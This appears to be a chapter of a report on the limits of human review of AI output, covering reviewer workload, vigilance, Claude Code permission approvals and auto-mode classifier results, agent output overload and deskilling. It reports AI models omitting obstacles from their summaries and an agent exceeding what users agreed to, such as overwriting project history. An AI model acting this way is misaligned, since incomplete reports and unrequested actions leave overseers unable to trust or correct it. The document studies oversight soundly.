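Marusich and some of the same colleagues found in 2024 that people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was than when they saw only the prediction. Their 2026 paper also reviews less encouraging evidence on language models. A model's explanation can be equally convincing whether or not the model is confident, and in a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, people given explanations tended to overestimate the model's accuracy. In 2025, Bo and colleagues compared several ways to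 guide people's reliance on language models, including highlighting uncertain passages. A permanent disclaimer tended to help people rely on the models appropriately. Other methods could reduce over-reliance, but people took longer to decide when using them.

Confidence figures are least useful when the system has a fault it can't detect. If an update stops the insurer's software from reading scanned physiotherapy letters, it may keep marking its hip denials as 99% certain. A reviewer who has learned to skip denials marked as near certain will miss all the mistaken ones.

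### Sources instead of the AI's own account

An AI's summary of its work can omit information the reviewer needs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

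An obstacle that an AI leaves out of its report can mislead a reviewer. Suppose the insurer's agent can't open the physiotherapist's letter and writes "no record of physiotherapy" in its summary. The summary is coherent and the denial follows from it. Asking the agent for a longer explanation may only produce a better-written version of the same error. The reviewer would find the mistake in seconds by checking the list of documents in the patient's file.

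The main reason to give reviewers the sources is that they can check the AI's account against them. A doctor's note, for example, doesn't change when the AI misreads it. However, the evidence that access to sources improves decisions is less direct than the evidence on explanations, and there are two reasons for doubt. Citing experts' information can reduce people's mistrust of AI, according to research that Marusich and colleagues review, so links might reassure reviewers who never open them. And if the AI chose the sources, they may leave out the same document that its summary does. Reviewers therefore need to be able to open the whole file, as well as the documents the AI selected.

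### A proof that nobody can read

Some outputs are too long for any reviewer to compare with anything. On 20 November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had produced the proof with Claude, and it filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it.

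A day later, the Lean community certified the proof as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what this took:

1. The statement of the hypothesis had to be right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
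3. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rest on only three standard axioms. The checkers worked on an inert export, so malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't have interfered with them. One independent checker finished checking the whole proof in under half an hour.

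Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic product helped test a proof that an Anthropic model had helped write. This matters little for the proof because anyone can rerun the checkers without Claude and compare the results. In an ordinary review it would be a serious weakness, as it was for the consultants who asked GPT-4 to check its own analysis.

The certification fits the definition of evaluation at the start of this section better than most human review does, because the checkers would have rejected the proof if a single step had been invalid. People judged the statement and the checkers, which were small enough to examine or had proofs of their own, rather than the 17 million lines.

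A person still has to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that state the release's results, including three statements about related functions that are not in Mathlib. In two of these, replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" would let in real exceptions and make the statement false. A checker that works correctly would never accept a proof of a false statement, so that mistake would come to light. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it can be true and provable without being the Riemann hypothesis, and every checker would then accept 17 million valid lines that prove the wrong thing.

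### Which outputs at work allow this

An employer can copy this method if a person can write a complete description of what makes an output right, and a program that doesn't depend on the AI can test the whole output against that description. Few office tasks meet both conditions, but many have parts that do.

| Output | What a program can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses' rota | Every shift has enough staff and nobody exceeds the limit on hours | Whether those are the right rules |
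| Records moved to a new database | No record is missing or altered | Whether each field means the same in both systems |
| Program code | It passes the tests | Whether the tests cover what users need |
| Contract search | Every quoted clause appears in its contract | Whether the search missed any contracts |
| Denial letter | The policy clause exists and the appeal deadline is correct | Whether the clause applies to this patient |
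| Strategy memo | The sums add up | Nearly everything else |

The rota is most like the proof because it is hard to write and easy to check, and the ward manager only has to read the rules. Code is harder to check, because passing tests shows only that the program works in the cases somebody tried. For some programs, engineers can prove that the code meets a specification, but they then face the mathematicians' problem of whether the specification matches what they meant.

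A denial depends on facts outside the computer, so no program can certify that the patient's record is complete, or that "some improvement" in a physiotherapist's letter means that the treatment worked. A second AI model could assess the denial, but its approval wouldn't be as conclusive as a proof checker's. *Innovating with Generative AI* points out that a model trained on past panels' decisions inherits the panels' biases. If the insurer trained a checking model on its reviewers' approvals, the model would learn to approve whatever they approve, including letters they didn't read. The results of appeals would be better training material, although they leave out patients who gave up on appealing.

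The insurer can still split the work of checking the letter, with a program checking the clause, the dates and the deadline, and the reviewer reading the physiotherapist's letter only to decide whether the treatment failed. Deciding that properly takes several minutes, but five reviewers handling 1,000 requests a day have about two minutes for each.

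## Reviewers with more output than they can read

The insurer's five reviewers have 2,100 minutes a day for 1,000 requests, or 2.1 minutes each. If a careful check takes 10 minutes, they have time for 210. Checking every letter carefully would take 24 reviewers.

The five reviewers can skim all the letters or check about a fifth of them carefully. Suppose they catch 15% of wrong letters when skimming and 80% when checking carefully. If they skim, they find 4.5 of the day's 30 wrong letters. If they carefully check 210 letters chosen at random, about 6.3 of those will be wrong, and they find 5. Either way, each reviewer finds roughly one wrong letter a day, and about 25 go out.

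| | Minutes per letter checked | Errors that day | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim all 1,000 | 2.1 | 30 | 4.5 | 25.5 |
| Check 210 of 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Skim all 2,000 | 1.05 | 60 | 4.5 | 55.5 |
| Check 210 of 2,000 | 10 | 60 | 5 | 55 |

When volume doubles, reviewers have about a minute for each letter they skim, and the table is based on the assumption that their catch rate also halves. They still find about five errors, but 55 get through instead of 25. A visitor to the office wouldn't notice the change, because the same five people would still be approving letters all day.

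Checking a sample catches more errors than skimming every letter if skimming catches less than 16.8% of them, so on these figures the choice is close. Sampling also lets reviewers measure how well the AI is doing. After four weeks, they would have found about 100 errors in 4,200 letters, enough for a decent estimate of the error rate. But the insurer requires someone to approve every letter. If reviewers spent 10 minutes on each, 790 letters would be waiting at the end of the first day and nearly 16,000 after four weeks. The requirement is meant to guarantee review, but it pushes reviewers to skim whether or not skimming catches more errors.

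Naito (2026) states in *Flow-by-Flow* that substantive review is possible only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L the time needed to review one properly and C the reviewers' total time. At the insurer, V × L is 10,000 minutes and C is 2,100, so careful review can cover 21% of the letters. The inequality is close to a truism, but L is hard to measure, and Naito says nobody has calibrated it.

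Naito divides L into identifying the kind of statement (such as a fact, an inference or an opinion), judging it by the appropriate standard, and responding to it, for example by writing a reasoned rejection. A more accurate AI mainly reduces the judging.

A model's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At those rates, the insurer would need 3,920 or 2,960 minutes of careful checking a day, both more than it has.

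There is evidence that giving reviewers less time makes them more lenient. Naito cites a 2017 study of American patent examiners by Frakes and Wasserman. When examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

### Watching for something rare

The calculation assumes that reviewers check the last letter of the day as carefully as the first. Psychologists have had reason to doubt this since the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them.

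In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face, one step a second, for two hours. The pointer jumped two steps at irregular intervals, twelve times in each half-hour, and the watchers had to press a key each time. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each later one. This decline in detection is called the vigilance decrement.

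Researchers have reproduced the decline many times but disagree about its cause. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that the apparent loss of ability may often be a growing reluctance to respond. In signal detection terms, the response criterion (c) rises while sensitivity (d′) stays the same. McCarley and Yamani (2021) tested 99 young adults and found evidence of lower sensitivity, greater reluctance to respond and complete lapses of attention.

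In Mackworth's task, a missed jump was gone a second later, whereas a letter stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. A tired reviewer could compensate by reading more slowly, but 2.1 minutes a letter leaves little time for that.

A second effect, the low-prevalence effect, depends on how rare the errors are and probably applies better to letters. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of screening luggage. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything get used to answering "no" and stop searching sooner.

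Fleck and Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of these misses happened because volunteers had got into a rhythm of pressing "no" and pressed it by accident. When volunteers could correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported on a harder search, using simulated X-rays of luggage, in which people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

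Evidence from radiology also points both ways. Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the share of abnormal chest X-rays between 2% and 28% and found no significant change in readers' accuracy. But they deliberately used a measure that excludes how readily a reader reports an abnormality, which rarity seems to change most. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal caseload over nine months. The radiologists, who were specialists doing their usual job, missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in one session, they missed 12%. The six knew that this session was a test, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

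About 3% of the insurer's letters are wrong, which is well within the range where the effect appears. If the AI improved, errors would be rarer still and reviewers would be worse at finding them. Patients would still be better off, because fewer errors would get past them. On Wolfe's figures, reviewers who look at 1,000 pictures miss 16 targets when there are 100 to find, and 3 when there are 10. But they also find only 7 targets instead of 84, so each hour of review achieves far less.

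### Permission requests in Claude Code

Reviewers of agents face a more fragmented kind of repetition, because the agent keeps stopping to ask for permission to continue. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many such requests. A reviewer can click "approve" with little effort, but Mitchell and colleagues explain that answering properly is tiring because the reviewer has to judge each step as an expert would while remembering the agent's plan, past actions and current progress.

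The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default it used to ask users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

A 97% approval rate for commands doesn't prove that users were careless, since that many of the commands may have been fine. The contrast with plans is more suggestive, because users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them and so were willing to push back on some things. But the comparison is loose, because a user may reject a plan just to get a different approach, while users have little reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

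To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, in which an AI classifier approves or blocks each command in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

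The classifier stopped 800 commands that testers let through, and testers stopped 6 that the classifier let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it missed.

Testers did worse in long sessions. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is what approval fatigue would look like, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures describe different people, and testers who click through quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth request. Fatigue also can't be the main problem, because testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Keeping everyone as alert as they were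 then would have raised the overall catch rate from 13.6% to about 17%.

Wolfe's volunteers, by comparison, found 70% of the tools even when only one picture in a hundred had one. They knew what they were looking for and had no other task. The testers had a coding task to finish, and the permission requests interrupted it.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point avoided the interruptions by switching off the requests or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with every request switched off. Requests that annoy people enough can therefore leave them with less protection than a more selective system would.

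### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It also benefits when agents run longer without stopping. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). These commercial interests don't make the count of 143 wrong, but a vendor chooses which comparisons to run and publish.

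The testers also had little to lose because they worked in an environment set up for the study. A developer whose own database was at risk would presumably look harder. But the planted command was clearly dangerous, while real ones are often ambiguous, and working developers answer these requests every day for months. The true catch rate could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to approach the classifier's.

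Evidence from real use also favours auto mode. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

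The experiment doesn't measure false alarms, and a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%. In an earlier test, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands from Anthropic's staff, so its results didn't come from blocking everything. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks Claude to "clean up" a piece of work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

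Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. This is compatible with the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, because they were answering one routine request after another. Someone examining a single change to a live database knows that it matters and can spend twenty minutes on it. Anthropic conceded in an earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for a person who reads every request carefully, but the experiment shows that few people do so when the requests keep coming.

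*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes the same problem with two imaginary safeguards for a coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred. If a proper look takes two minutes, the five hundred need almost 17 hours, and the person starts to approve them unread, even though most people would call the second safeguard safer. Sending people only the risky actions would help if everyone agreed on which those were, but when several reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, they agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An attacker can also exploit a tired reviewer by flooding them with requests.

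### Offices where agents outwrite their readers

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of deployed agent systems in 26 fields, in which 74% of the systems depended mainly on people to evaluate the results. Most of the systems ran for at most ten steps before somebody intervened, which keeps the reading manageable, but agents at Anthropic now run for much longer.

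In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) call human attention the bottleneck for what agents can produce. By August 2026, employees' agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The researchers estimated that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the breakdown by department:

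| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

The output runs to more than six million words, which would take an estimated 424 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A week has 168 hours, so an engineer who never slept could read about 40% of the output in a week.

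Much of the six million is rough working that agents produce on the way to a result, so nobody needs to read it all and the figure overstates the necessary reading. It also understates the time needed for each page that matters, because 250 words a minute is a comfortable speed for reading a novel but far too fast for finding a mistake in a contract. The figure shows that staff have to choose what to read, but not how much they should read.

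Choosing is harder when every agent's request seems equally urgent. One engineer quoted by Hochstein compares agents to small children, who want a juice box opened as urgently as they want help with a bleeding finger. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. "Meta-work", which means building tools to monitor agents and managing what they do, rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions. Some of that work is setting one agent to review another or to sort other agents' requests, which takes attention even though it is meant to save it.

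The overload hasn't obviously made the code worse. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says that engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than code written by people. This is good evidence that unread output isn't mostly rubbish, but it covers only faults that somebody noticed, and programs come with automatic tests that a letter to a patient doesn't have. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) says that some outside researchers have questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, partly because it appeared shortly before an expected stock-market listing. Anthropic also sells agents, which gives it some interest in describing people as the slow part of the work.

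Elsewhere, people often have to read AI-generated text they never asked for. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. A Chinese account of the study, 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), describes what interviewees called "Claude grenades", in which an enthusiast generates seven pages of instructions, sends them to the IT team and moves on. Generating them may take seconds, but a colleague then spends ten minutes or more working out what the sender wants.

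In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang, two researchers in New Zealand, report the same shift among expert reviewers, drawing on an industry panel and conversations with organisations. Their comment article has no stated sample or method, so it can illustrate the problem but not measure it. They write that the author of a report used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that AI has reversed the proportions. Someone with no expertise can now produce a plausible 50-page report in half an hour or less, and an expert then needs hours to correct it.

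Reviewers become overloaded when authors use the time they save to produce more reports. Suppose a report once took 40 hours to write and 10 to review, and now takes 2 to write and 8 to review. The reviewer's share of the work has risen from 20% to 80%, but each report takes two hours less to review. In a 40-hour week, however, the author can now produce 20 reports instead of one, and those need 160 hours of review.

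Tate and Yang say that reviewers in this position sometimes "let it go". They describe burnout and high turnover among these experts. If the experts leave, an employer may replace them with junior staff who trust AI output more and approve it faster, which would look like an improvement to a manager who tracks approvals per hour.

### "Hire more reviewers"

The insurer could solve this by employing the 24 reviewers it needs, as long as the number of requests stays at 1,000. It would pay 19 more salaries, but a careful check that catches 80% of errors would leave 6 wrong letters a day instead of 25. Organisations that complain about overload have often not paid for the review they promised. One company aimed to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months, a senior manager there told Tate and Yang.

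Hiring works less well when volume keeps growing. Naito compares a workload that grows by a fixed percentage each year with a staff that grows by a fixed number. A workload that starts at W₀ and grows at rate g reaches W₀(1 + g)ᵗ after t years. It eventually exceeds the staff's capacity, however many people the organisation starts with, because compound growth always overtakes linear growth. If the organisation hires nobody else, doubling the staff delays this by ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is 2.6 years at 30% growth.

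Suppose the insurer hires enough people to have 48 reviewers when it needs 24. With requests growing by 30% a year, it will be short of reviewers again after 2.6 years. Hiring another five people every year would extend this to about four years. Halving the growth rate would roughly double the 2.6 years without further hiring.

Thirty percent is slow by the standards of companies that use agents heavily. Anthropic's staff tripled in a year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, and few employers could hire that fast. Yet the number of code changes per engineer rose fivefold in six months. Hiring more engineers doesn't reduce that figure, because each new engineer also uses agents. Only people who review without producing code would lighten the load, and their number would have to grow as fast as the agents' output. The number of changes is a crude measure of reviewing work, because five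 small changes may take no longer to read than one large one.

Naito limits the argument to fields where anyone can submit material, and notes that a hospital whose staff use AI on a fixed number of patients may keep up. The insurer is somewhere between these cases, because its customers won't fall ill 30% more often each year, but hospitals could use AI to send it more and longer requests. AI may already have had a similar effect on patent applications. Japan's patent office received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting.

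Better AI could also reduce the need for review, but only if the error rate falls faster than volume rises. Naito imagines an agency that receives three times as many applications because developers use AI, but makes mistakes half as often because its screening has improved. It would still approve 50% more harmful applications than before. An employer has more control over volume than a patent office. It can limit how many AI-written reports its staff send for review, or make the sender check them first. The insurer can't fairly tell patients to ask for less treatment, so it would have to decide which letters need a person's full ten minutes.

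Even a reviewer who has ten minutes to check the work may use them badly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed defects that produced no warning, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed those defects.

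## Reviewers who lack the skill to find the error

Ten minutes for each letter helps only if the reviewer knows what to look for. Suppose three people each get ten minutes to review the hip denial in which the insurer's AI system reported "no record of physiotherapy" because it couldn't open the physiotherapist's scanned letter.

A nurse with long orthopaedic experience reads the summary, agrees that patients should try physiotherapy before this operation, and approves the denial. An engineer who maintains the system knows it reports unreadable scans as missing documents, so she opens the scanned letter. It describes eight sessions of physiotherapy and "some improvement", and she can't tell whether that means the treatment worked. An auditor couldn't interpret the letter either, but he compares this month's denials with last month's and sees hip denials have doubled. He knows someone should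 stop the system from denying hip operations for now, but he doesn't know which denials were wrong.

The nurse knows the subject, the engineer knows how this AI fails, and the auditor knows how to oversee a system. Overseeing means choosing which outputs to examine, comparing them with something independent and deciding when to intervene. Being good at the task doesn't guarantee that someone will do this. In the heart-sound trial, for example, most physicians never reported that the AI had got worse, even though they rejected many of its answers. One person can learn all three skills, but a professional licence usually certifies only knowledge of the subject.

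### Experienced graders who graded everything again

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports that people confused overseeing an AI's work with redoing it. In workshops, 12 experienced graders, half from computer science and half from psychology, checked an AI's marking of 82 student answers. They had a sample solution and 20 minutes, which is less than 15 seconds an answer.

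Most of them started to grade every answer by hand and compare their marks with the AI's, which they found slow and frustrating. "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything," one said. Another blamed the layout, which looked like an ordinary pile of exams and brought back old habits. A third thought it was hard to focus on the system when they knew so little about it.

Afterwards they thought of better approaches, such as checking unusual answers, answers given no marks or full marks, and cases where a harsh mark would make a student fail. Some also suggested checking whatever was easiest or most fun, which would make the job more pleasant but is unrelated to where the AI makes mistakes. Two of the groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests when they designed their own screens, because such buttons can lead people to grade again.

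Faas and colleagues didn't report how many of the AI's errors the graders found, so we can't tell from the workshops whether regrading caught fewer than another method would have. None of the graders had experience of AI grading, and regrading was a natural response to the instruction they received. Regrading all 82 answers couldn't work, but regrading a dozen randomly chosen ones without looking at the AI's marks would have been a sensible way to estimate its error rate.

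### Bainbridge's argument

Graders who have marked hundreds of exams at least know a wrong mark when they see one. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation would gradually deprive people of such knowledge. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was writing about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits, and the argument runs as follows:

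1. Designers automate what they can. People keep the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over needs more skill than normal operation, because something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work.
3. Skill fades when people don't use it, and they acquire it only by doing the work and seeing the results. Classroom teaching alone doesn't stick.
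4. Automation removes the routine work that used to provide this practice.
5. An automated plant therefore needs more skilled operators than a manual one, but produces fewer. The first generation copes because it learned by working manually, and later generations can't.

Bainbridge adds a difficulty that training can't remove. If an organisation installed the computer because it decides better than people, the person monitoring it has to judge decisions they couldn't have made as well themselves. They can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable, and they may have no good basis for doing even that.

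The first premise describes current software work fairly well. According to 华尔街见闻's account of Anthropic's employment report, teams that used Claude heavily found they could hand it more and more basic coding and debugging. The second premise fits an insurer less well. A failing reactor sets off alarms and gives its operators seconds or minutes to act, whereas a reviewer can hold a letter until the next day. The AI can also get easy cases wrong. Any clerk could have read the scan that the system missed. Because the bad denial looks just like the good ones, the skill at risk is noticing an error more than handling an emergency.

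### Do experts lose skills they stop using?

The best-known evidence for the third premise comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The software was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards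 (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The patients may have changed as well as the doctors. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people off their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of why 37% of the patients had been referred or of how long the doctors spent looking. Margondai and colleagues, summarising the published objections, note that the number of advanced adenomas found did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

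Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days when the software was on, down from 28.4% before they had it. In an earlier randomised trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to about 34%. Something seems to have lowered detection whether the software was on or off. A loss of skill could explain this, but a different mix of patients would explain it at least as easily.

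Three months is also a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget how to find an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues rely on the same point when they argue that the doctors' skills were unlikely to have changed for other reasons. If AI did cause the fall, reduced attention is a more plausible explanation than lost ability. They similarly suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. An employer would want to know which it was, because practice restores a lost skill but may do little for someone who has stopped concentrating.

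A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. The study covered 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even when they worked without AI, while weaker doctors' performance without it did not change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring, but points out that the doctors included no beginners and that some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI.

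A letter to the journal about this study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. But patients were not randomly assigned to the groups, so the group without AI may simply have included more seriously ill patients.

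These studies don't settle whether experienced doctors lose skill by using AI, and they measure how well doctors work when the AI is off. A reviewer has to notice the AI's errors while using it. An older experiment with pilots comes closer to testing that. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away some of the automation. The pilots could still fly by hand, even those who rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If reviewing is like flying in this way, the insurer's nurse might still know as much about hips after five years of approving letters, but be slower to suspect that a document is missing.

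### Do beginners still learn?

The fourth premise matters more for people who never had the skill to find the error. Shen and Tamkin's *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library with or without AI help. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill they would need to review an AI's code.

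Other experiments also found harm. In one part of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked through reading problems, some with AI. After the researchers took the AI away, people who had used it solved 76% of the remaining problems, while those who had never had it solved 89%. The people who had used AI also skipped more problems.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found instead that access to AI improved learning. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic and write an essay, and let a randomly chosen half use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. *Does generative AI narrow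 education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports no harm from earlier AI use when participants answered follow-up questions without it, and a modest gain for less educated participants.

Part of the explanation seems to be what people ask the AI to do. Most of Contractor and Reyes' students asked for explanations and did the writing themselves. The few who let the AI write handed in better essays on the day, but the advantage was gone by the following week. Among Shen and Tamkin's engineers, those who kept thinking about the problem learned more than those who delegated it. People chose how to use the AI in both experiments, so the better learners may just have been more interested. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a school experiment that supports the explanation better, because the researchers chose the tool. Pupils with an unrestricted chatbot did worse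 in mathematics once they lost it, while a version designed as a tutor largely avoided the harm.

This is bad news for the insurer, because its reviewers receive a finished decision and letter. They are much more like the students who had the AI write the essay than the students who asked it to explain. A new reviewer could approve letters for years with very little practice at deciding requests. However, these experiments lasted minutes or hours, with at most a week's delay before the last test. As *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* warns, they don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

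A manager may not notice that a trainee isn't learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people scored higher on logic puzzles while they could use AI than they did later without it. The insurer should therefore assess trainees on requests they decide unaided.

### Training people to expect errors

Organisations often respond to over-reliance by telling staff that AI makes mistakes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared this kind of warning with first-hand experience of errors. Their 24 participants ran a simulated plant with help from a system that diagnosed faults. Some were only told that the system could be wrong, while others saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those who had seen it fail checked its later advice more thoroughly. The researchers concluded that such training reduces complacency but may not eliminate it.

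Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Putting the failures into training avoids this, as long as trainees know afterwards which ones were staged. But nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so Bainbridge recommends also teaching general strategies for investigating a problem, and finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. At the insurer, reviewers told to open the scans if the summary mentions a missing document would catch one known fault, but they might also catch unforeseen ones if they were taught to look for the document that would prove the denial wrong.

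Bad AI advice can still mislead people who have had general training in AI. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half saw language-model advice that was correct in all six written cases, and the other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Average diagnostic scores were about 85% with the correct advice and 73% with the flawed advice.

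The trial can't show how much the course helped, because all 44 physicians had taken it. But it does show that a hospital can't assume its trained doctors will catch a model's errors. The course taught the physicians about AI in general, whereas Bahner and colleagues' participants saw the failures of the system they were about to use. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of training in the same trial. That comparison matters because some laws require organisations to train overseers, and a general course is the cheaper way to comply.

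### Where the next reviewers come from

The last step of Bainbridge's argument depends on both what people learn and whom employers hire. Since early 2025, juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires and from 21% to 14% of all its technical staff, according to figures from Wilmers and colleagues quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026).

The number of juniors may have grown even though their share fell from 21% to 14%. If Anthropic's technical staff tripled along with the rest of the company, a group of 100 people with 21 juniors would have become a group of 300 with 42. The company would have twice as many juniors as before, with about six experienced colleagues for each of them instead of about four.

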